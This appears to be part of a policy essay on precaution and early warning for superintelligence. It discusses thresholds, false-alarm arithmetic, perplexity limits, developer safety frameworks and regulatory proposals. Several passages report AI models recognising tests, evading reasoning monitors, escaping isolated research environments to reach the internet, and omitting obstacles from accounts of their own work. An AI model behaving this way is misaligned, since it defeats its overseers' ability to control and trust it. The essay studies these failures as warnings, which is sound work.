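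The other solution is to require evidence before a possibility counts. Gardiner considers only credible threats, and even the strong principle that Sunstein criticises requires a minimum of scientific plausibility. The stranger's story doesn't count because nothing supports it. This threshold is vaguer than a numerical one, and regulators could use it to dismiss an inconvenient danger. But it can be applied even when nobody can estimate the probability, and it excludes invented dangers on both sides.

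Most of the case for caution about superintelligence does not rely on tiny probabilities. A 5 percent risk of extinction would mean an expected 415 million deaths among people now alive, which is serious even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the real risk is one in a billion should argue that the estimates are wrong, because the paradoxes of tiny probabilities are no reason to ignore a risk of several percent.

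### Recombinant DNA and the Large Hadron Collider

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire new resistance to antibiotics, or carry genes from viruses that cause tumours, and then escape from the laboratory. Nobody had shown that this would happen. The voluntary moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

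The scientists at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with graded safeguards. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared. The delay did little lasting damage to the field. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

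The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, opened in 2008 without a moratorium. Critics feared that its collisions might create microscopic black holes or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, asked a group of physicists, most of them its own staff, to review the danger. They replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing collisions at least as energetic, and far more of them than the collider would, for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

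That argument had a gap, because cosmic rays would produce black holes that fly straight through the Earth, whereas the collider might produce slower ones that stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Astronomers see such stars survive for a very long time, so black holes of the dangerous kind evidently do not destroy them.

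Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that even a good safety argument may contain a mistake. The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a developer argues that the risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. A developer that claims an extremely small risk therefore has to show that its reasoning is extremely reliable.

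AI developers cannot use the kind of evidence physicists drew from cosmic rays, because superintelligence has no natural track record. The recombinant DNA case is closer, because the scientists faced a new danger, stopped and then resumed in stages. But they were a small community that worked mostly in universities, and commercial competition was only beginning. An AI company that delayed for seven months today could lose its lead and many billions of dollars. Biologists could also weaken their bacteria and still do useful experiments, whereas developers of superintelligence want the capability that makes it dangerous.

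No disaster followed in either case, but this does not show whether the precautions were necessary or sufficient. Berg and his colleagues had to decide before anyone knew how serious the danger was. Their moratorium had few drawbacks and gave people time to find out, which was a good reason to call it even though the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared.

### More's proactionary principle

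In the mid-2000s, the philosopher Max More proposed a rival rule, the proactionary principle. It starts from people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. Under the principle, people considering a restriction should rely on science instead of popular fear, count the opportunities they would lose, and give known dangers priority over hypothetical ones. He also wants restrictions to be proportionate, and would consider them only if the possible harm is serious and reasonably probable.

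More's best argument is that if people stop every activity they do not understand, they may never understand it. Doctors discovered some blood groups only because they gave transfusions before they fully understood the procedure. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration reacted so cautiously, in More's view, that it set back the whole field by years. He thinks the agency could have required better-informed consent and extra safeguards while other research continued.

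The argument applies to AI safety as well. Researchers have studied real models and learned a great deal about how they cheat and recognise tests. A ban on all such research would force researchers to guess. But trial and error works only when people survive to learn from the errors. Doctors learned from a failed transfusion that killed a patient, but if a superintelligence permanently escaped human control, nobody could use the lesson.

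More's requirement that a harm be reasonably probable causes a similar problem, because it would leave a government unable to restrict superintelligence when nobody can estimate the danger. The Wingspread wording has the opposite defect. It could stop a harmless experiment because nobody can prove it is safe.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) takes a position closer to More's. It argues that risk frameworks derived from the precautionary principle do not suit large language models, and recommends regulating particular applications case by case. This approach would leave room for experiments but would not cover a company that uses a model only to build the next one.

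A better division would depend on whether people could undo the result. Researchers who study a small, isolated model should have the freedom that More wants, and a government that wants to stop them should have to explain why. A developer that wants to hand most of its research to a frontier model should first have to show that people could take the work back. Developers would have an interest in describing every step as reversible, so someone else has to check whether it is.

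## Early warning: how it works and what it has led to

People who agree not to wait for proof still have to decide what to act on and when. A measurement helps only if they can respond to it in time, just as a smoke alarm helps only if people can leave the building.

### The parts of a warning system

A warning system has six parts. For the developer that wants a model to do most of the research on its successor, they could look like this:

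- The indicator is what people measure, here the share of the model's research that the staff can explain without help from AI.
- The threshold is the level that triggers a response, such as fewer than 95 good explanations in 100 samples.
- The check is the procedure that produces the measurement. Outside auditors draw the samples every month and judge the explanations.
- The person with authority is a named safety officer, who can order the response without the chief executive's consent.
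- The response is something the company has already chosen. It takes the model off research until the staff have caught up.
- The lead time is the gap between the warning and the harm. Taking the model off research needs a week, and the successor is still months away.

This indicator measures how well people understand the research. Most AI companies instead measure what their models can do, because a model too weak to cause a disaster needs no special safeguards. Their tests don't show whether the safeguards are keeping up, but this indicator doesn't show how much damage a misunderstanding could do.

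### Asbestos

Britain had a warning about asbestos a century before it banned the material. The European Environment Agency collected cases like this in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The chapter on asbestos, by David Gee and Morris Greenberg, starts in 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. Soon afterwards a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom.

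Anyone could have tested that claim by counting deaths among asbestos workers, but for decades nobody did. In 1930 a government study found lung disease in two-thirds of the long-serving workers at one factory. Dust rules followed in 1931, but inspectors enforced them poorly. Britain banned the last form of asbestos in 1999.

Deane and Murray supplied an indicator, but there was no threshold at which anyone had to act on it, and nobody had the job of checking further. The lead time was also much shorter than it looked, because the cancers usually appear decades after someone breathes in asbestos fibres. By the time the deaths were impossible to ignore, many of the people who would become victims over the next thirty years had already breathed them in. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to one of these cancers was plausible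 but unproven, instead of in 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims.

The agency chose asbestos already knowing that it had proved harmful, so the case can't show how often early warnings are wrong. In a second volume, from 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that only four were genuine false alarms, though reviewers less sympathetic to precaution might have counted more.

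### False alarms

Suppose 5 percent of new model generations are dangerous. A test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 generations, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged generations, about 32 percent, are dangerous.

A director who has seen two alarms in three come to nothing may stop listening. Whether she should depends on what a response costs and what it prevents. Suppose a pause costs C and prevents a loss of H if the model really is dangerous. Pausing after an alarm is worthwhile when

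0.32 × H > C

so when the loss is more than about 3.1 times the cost of the pause. Without the test, she could only pause before every generation or before none, and pausing every time would make sense only if the loss were more than 20 times the cost.

Suppose a pause sets a developer back 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 when a generation is dangerous. Over 1,000 generations, a developer that never pauses loses 500 units, and one that always pauses loses 1,000. A developer that pauses only after an alarm loses 140 to pauses and 50 to the five dangerous generations that the test misses, or 190 in all. That is far less than under either of the other policies, even though most of the alarms are false.

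Five of the 860 generations that pass the test without an alarm, or about 0.6 percent, are still dangerous. If a dangerous model would do more than 172 times as much harm as a pause, the developer should pause even when the model passes. By most people's values, human extinction is far more than 172 times as bad as a three-month delay, so passing this test would not justify going ahead if the danger is that large.

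These sums hold only if a pause removes the whole danger. If it removes half, the loss has to be twice as large in each case to justify pausing. A developer can reduce false alarms by adding a second test and pausing only when both raise the alarm. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 81 percent of the pauses are justified. But the developer then catches only 81 percent of the dangerous generations instead of 90, and the second test takes time.

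### Lead time

Suppose a model's ability at some dangerous task doubles every four months, and the developer sets its threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level. Ability has to double twice to go from the threshold to the dangerous level, so the developer has eight months of warning.

The developer tests every three months, so a model that crosses the threshold just after a test goes unnoticed for almost three months. The directors then take two months to decide, and the engineers take four to install new safeguards. The whole process can take nine months, in which case the safeguards arrive a month too late. If the crossing is equally likely to fall at any point between two tests, the safeguards are late in one case out of three.

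The developer could cut the nine months to seven by testing every month. If the directors instead chose the response beforehand and needed only two weeks to confirm the alarm, the total would be seven and a half months. The developer could also lower the threshold to an eighth of the dangerous level and gain four months of warning, but more harmless models would then set off the alarm.

These margins disappear if progress speeds up. If ability doubles every three months, the warning shrinks to six months, and the decision and the engineering take up all of that time. A developer whose models are speeding up its own research therefore has to keep lowering its thresholds. Ability may also jump. A new model four times as capable as the last one can pass the threshold and the danger level at once, and then only a forecast made before training would have given any warning.

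### The thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

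A model counts as High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It counts as Critical if it can do AI research with no human help, or if the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. The second Critical test gives a late warning, because the company must sustain that pace for months before it is sure it has crossed the line. In three months at five times the 2024 pace, it would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress.

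Anthropic's policy has worked in a similar way. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that it would. Anthropic acted because the model might have crossed a threshold, which is the kind of precaution the principle requires.

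The company's threshold for research, two years of progress in one year, is harder to apply because METR thought the true speed-up could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. That much uncertainty leaves the company free to decide whether the threshold has been met.

### Perplexity

A test of hacking or biology measures only the danger its designers had in mind. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a more general indicator in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to compare their models by this measure and agree on limits tied to it.

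Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a passage of text that it did not see in training. Before each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss over the passage is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that average.

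Suppose the passage has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. The losses are 0.69 and 1.39, the average is 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity on its own internal code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that models below 0.8 developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and that one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems in quick succession. He thinks research on how to train models could produce a similarly rapid series of results as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

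He expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 and says he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes a first limit that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

Perplexity is useful as a warning sign because developers know it during training, before anyone uses the model, and can forecast it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, as described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Such a forecast could give lead time even when a new model is about to pass several thresholds at once. Perplexity is also probably harder for a model to fake than a test of dangerous skills, because training works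 directly to lower it.

But nobody knows which score is dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would be a guess based on a few past models.

Perplexity also covers only pretraining, the first stage of making a model. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. A warning system based on perplexity alone would have given no warning during that time.

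Pachocki names two further problems. Text contains some randomness that no model can predict, so scores will level off at an unknown floor, and near that floor small gains may mean large jumps in ability. Developers also use different test texts and split text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft avoided this second problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, split into the same tokens. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had published no score, and thezvi suggests the legal restrictions on a newly listed company may keep it from doing so until mid-December.

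The proposal still lacks most parts of a warning system. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Eight days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to evolve and developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) observes that they did not say who would enforce the limits, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores.

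In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, since a limit that rises only after developers meet a condition is still a limit, although developers cannot break it if it has no number.

### A warning system for the whole industry

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) focuses on what should happen after a warning. The July proposal borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, regulators checked banks one by one and missed the risks building up across all of them. Mehta sees the same gap in AI, and a second one between discovering a danger and acting on it. The proposed system would include the models that developers use internally, which most laws don't cover.

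In the first layer of early warning, company testers, outside researchers or government evaluators report to a government office when they find dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping oversight, security breaches or failures of alignment. The office sorts the reports by severity and sends each to a working group for that kind of danger. The group is independent of the company that reported and already has a plan, such as cutting the model off from the network or withdrawing access to it. If several companies report the same weakness, the office can see a pattern that no single company could.

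The second layer sets how much protection each model needs. One of its three measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day. A model with a C of 100, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 scores 40. If its developer confines it so that R drops to 0.05, it scores 4.

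The other measures cover how thoroughly people have tested the model and how consistently it behaves under pressure. An hour of testing counts for more if the tester is independent and has full access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 200 hours, while 300 hours by equally independent testers with full access count as 300. A model with a high damage score, or one that behaves inconsistently, needs more safeguards. If it also fails a test for a dangerous ability, the safeguards tighten at once.

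Mehta's design fits AI development better than most, but the damage score has a weakness. A model that twenty researchers use to design its successor has few users, so it might score low even though its faults could pass into every later model. Mehta sets a small minimum for R above a certain level of ability, which helps only if the minimum is high enough. A is measured relative to the most autonomous system of the day, so it is always 1 for that system, no matter how autonomous such systems become.

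The institutions are also missing. Mehta suggests two offices in the US Commerce Department for the central role but acknowledges that neither can require companies to report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 other countries up to August and found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses in fewer than 30 percent of them.

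### Alarms that stay silent

Tests can stop working when models reach the top of the scale, as happened with Anthropic's most concrete research tests. Models that recognise tests cause a worse problem. OpenAI published a safety report on its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki hopes to replace those monitors.

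GPT-6 Astra recognized about half of its tests as tests. If dangerous models did so at the same rate and behaved well whenever they did, the test in the earlier example would catch 45 percent of them instead of 90. An alarm would be right 19 percent of the time instead of 32. More seriously, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous would rise from about 1 in 172 to 1 in 32, yet people would feel safer because there would be fewer alarms.

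Testers can detect a drop like this by planting known faults. For example, they could train a model to be dangerous in a known way, add it to the tests and see whether the alarm goes off. This method has the same limits here as it does for AI monitors.

The developers also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. OpenAI decides whether its models have reached Critical, and Anthropic decides whether its research has doubled in speed. When the evidence is unclear, a company is likely to ask for more if finding that it had crossed a threshold would cost it billions.

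A company can also rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it. Some changes are improvements, because early thresholds were vague and developers have learned a lot since. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the break-in at Hugging Face, and keeping the old rules after that would have been foolish. Outsiders could tell an improvement from an evasion more easily if the old threshold stayed in force until an independent body had approved the new one.

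### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a step it described as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, about seven months after the first High rating. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at that level.

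OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that the company limited the release because of the model's hacking skills. OpenAI planned to open Astra to paying ChatGPT users within days, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

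This is a sensible response to customers who might misuse the model. It does much less to address what a model might do inside OpenAI, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running.

Three days after the release began, Pachocki published his own warning. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI* reports that he wanted minimum safety standards, set by law or international agreement, that companies would have to meet before scaling further. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, agreed about the danger but told the BBC that the warning might be taken for hype unless OpenAI gave its concrete reasons. OpenAI gave some of those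 reasons in November, when it published its perplexity scores.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The two-week pause covered work on models meant for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.

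The September pause was broader, covering training, testing and most internal use of the most capable models. It began after a model in training got onto the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, work resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses, and it cut off the models' internet access.

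The eleven-day pause was therefore useful for finding existing dangers, but it is less clear whether it was long enough to remove them. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more skill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

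Incidents set off both pauses. The Critical rating restricted Astra's release and some internal work, but OpenAI stopped training on a large scale only after its agents had escaped. An escape that does little damage is still an early warning of a worse one, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting on it. But it chose its response after the escape, and its only stated condition for resuming was that it be confident in its new safeguards, which OpenAI itself would judge.

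Anthropic said its decision to delay its next model by six weeks had nothing to do with any safety incident, so the delay is not an example of a warning that worked.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). A test result stopped the release before the model had harmed any customer, as a warning system should.

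The successor came out on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's accounts of its own work omit obstacles it ran into more often than GPT-6 Astra's did. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be better than the cancelled model, which the public cannot examine. But OpenAI had announced no minimum standard for honest reporting, so nobody outside the company can say whether GPT-6.2 met the standard or OpenAI changed it.

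GPT-6.2 Astra is also better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser, it ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. No model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI still rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and tightened its refusals. The company conceded that this would hinder some legitimate security research, so the precaution also burdens people who defend computer systems.

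OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI has released to the public at that level. Infobae reports that, before extending the model's use inside the company, OpenAI tested its behaviour, improved the isolation of its own research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. This is the clearest case so far of a threshold leading to better control over research. However, the measures do not limit the pace of research, and thezvi doubts that they would be enough when they mattered most.

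### Anthropic's dropped pledge

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had a reason, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

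The change still removes the most important part of a warning system, a response fixed in advance. A pause would be most valuable when several companies are racing towards the same threshold, which is also when a company is least likely to have a significant lead. If every company makes its pause depend on being ahead, at most one of them will ever have to stop. OpenAI's provision for relaxing its requirements after a competitor's release has a similar weakness.

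The headline was premature, since OpenAI paused twice that year without any such pledge. Anthropic could also have kept a weaker form of the promise by committing to pause whenever its main rivals agreed to pause too and let outsiders check.

### Completing precaution, or putting it off

A threshold can help people who disagree about a risk agree on a precaution. Suppose one director puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent and another at 50 percent. They will probably disagree about whether to stop today, but both can accept a rule that stops training if a model evades its monitors in more than a stated share of tests, because the first expects that this won't happen and the second expects that it will. The rule also avoids a halt based on fear alone, which would be hard to justify to the public as proportionate.

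Critics can answer that such a rule lets development continue until a warning is triggered, so each flaw in the tests favours the developer. For decades, asbestos manufacturers could say that nobody had proved the danger. An AI company can say that it is monitoring the situation, which sounds more responsible, but if its monitoring would miss the danger, development continues just as it would have without monitoring.

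Early warning depends heavily on what people do when a test stops working. They could decide beforehand to treat that as an alarm. Under that rule, once Anthropic's models had maxed out its tests, the company would have had to find better tests or apply the stronger safeguards anyway. When OpenAI found that a new model was better at evading its monitors, it would have had to hold off using the model in research until it had monitors that worked. The rule would delay some safe models only because the tests were poor, but it would also give developers a strong motive to pay for good ones.

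Even good tests are not enough when the harm can't be reversed, because a small share of dangerous models will always pass. For widespread and irreversible dangers, the World Internet Conference recommends setting thresholds before deployment and ensuring by then that people can take over, roll back or shut down the system. For a model that will do its developer's research, public deployment is too late, and the developer would need those options before training starts.

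Pachocki's proposal will soon show which way the industry is going. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, and thezvi notes that an unreleased model is already ahead of GPT-6.2. If developers reach the range between 0.70 and 0.68 before agreeing on a limit, they will have an accurate record of their progress towards it but, like the British factory inspectors, no rule requiring anyone to act on that record.

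## Four policies for superintelligence under uncertainty

No country had a law specifically about superintelligence in October 2026, according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that his country had effectively banned it anyway, because it lacks the energy and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. But companies can build data centres and Parliament can change copyright law, and neither obstacle depends on whether people could control a superintelligence.

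Anyone writing such a law does so without knowing when superintelligence will come, whether people can control it, or whether countries could check that others were keeping an agreement. The four main policies differ largely in what they assume about these unknowns.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a start-up that aims to automate all work, told Patel in the 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away* that they expected AGI in 2045 or later. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in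 farming, transport, law, finance and cities, and he expects AI to need similar changes.

These forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. Clark is predicting full recursive self-improvement, which could happen inside one company, while Erdil and Besiroglu are making predictions about the whole economy. AI might build its own successor in 2028 and still take decades to replace lawyers and builders.

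A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers showed how much a question's wording can affect forecasts. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, which is nearly the same event, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. A year earlier, the date for the question about tasks was 2060. The survey is older than every model discussed here, so its dates are little use now, but lawmakers should still check exactly which event a forecast describes.

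Newer experiments haven't settled the timing. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. The result is striking, but it covers only one problem and compares the models with only two people, so it doesn't show when AI could do all of the research.

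Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be good enough to control much stronger systems. It believes AI could outpace human oversight on the present course but remains "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This lack of evidence does not prove that the techniques will fail.

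The third unknown is whether a slowdown could be verified. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American reports that the company said the leading labs would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, as missile inspectors could count launchers, but from outside the building, a forbidden training run may look much like any other heavy computing.

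### Acting too early or too late

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a large group of experts, calls the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may burden useful technology to prevent a danger that never comes, but if they wait for good evidence, the danger may arrive before they respond.

If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 and the new agency needed eighteen months to hire staff and write rules, inspections would begin at the end of 2028. Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by then. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, inspectors would instead spend more than fifteen years looking for a capability that did not yet exist, using rules written for 2027's AI systems.

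Congress can't undo a catastrophe, but it can repeal an unnecessary law, even though the agency that enforces it and any companies that profit from it will resist. This is a reason to act early, as precaution does, but it doesn't justify every early law, because a bad one could drive research into secret projects.

Some measures would help if superintelligence came in three years and would do little harm if it never came. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks Congress could require companies to stop foreign governments from stealing their models before they train more powerful ones. He also sees signs of large majorities for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring kill switches. People disagree about what to do beyond these measures.

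### Prohibition until people can control it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, from a broad coalition, repeated the demand and also called for mandatory off-switches and a ban on AI designed so that it can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown.

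Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A permanent ban is harder to defend than a conditional one, because it would stay in force even if researchers proved that people could control superintelligence.

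None of these texts explains how to stop another country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that does. The United States and China would lead a coalition that:

- bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22;
- moves every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, measured in Nvidia H100s, into facilities that inspectors can monitor;
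- bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

The limits on chips support the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in training. At that rate, sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so someone with a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban.

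The policy bans research because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. If that amount halved every year, after ten years a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that takes 10^27 today. Governments would have to lower the limit, stop the research, or both. Stopping research means policing papers and conversations, which would seriously restrict scientists and be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

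Supporters of prohibition put human control first and assume that control is unproven, that superintelligence might come soon, and that countries can verify a halt. The last assumption is the weakest. A government that cheated successfully could end up as the only one with superintelligence. MIRI replies that few companies can make advanced chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and the parties need not trust one another if they can inspect. This is plausible for today's huge data centres but would become less so as the necessary computing power fell, which is a reason to make such an agreement early.

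The agreement is also much broader than its aim requires. It would let companies keep running existing models but stop them from training new ones as large as those people already use safely. That could be proportionate if superintelligence were two years away, but hardly if it were forty.

Supporters should reconsider if independent researchers repeatedly find bad aims that others have hidden in models, and keep succeeding as the models grow more capable. They should also reconsider if governments run a practice inspection and the inspectors miss a large training run.

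### Development at a controlled pace

Dario Amodei rejects a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation, which HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises in most detail:

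- Risk assessment: developers assess a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, not just before release, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or organisations they license test for dangers such as loss of control, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
- Embedded evaluators: outsiders work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
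- A speed limit: after developing a significantly more capable model, a company must wait before using it to improve future frontier models.
- Pacing: an agency sets levels of capability, with safety requirements for each, and blocks models that don't meet them even if no disaster is imminent.

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could lengthen. A fixed wait has little effect while AI research is slow but a large effect once it is fast. The table assumes that a company does all its research with its newest model and has to wait after each new model.

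| Waiting period | 120 days of research per model | 30 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 models a year | 12.2 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

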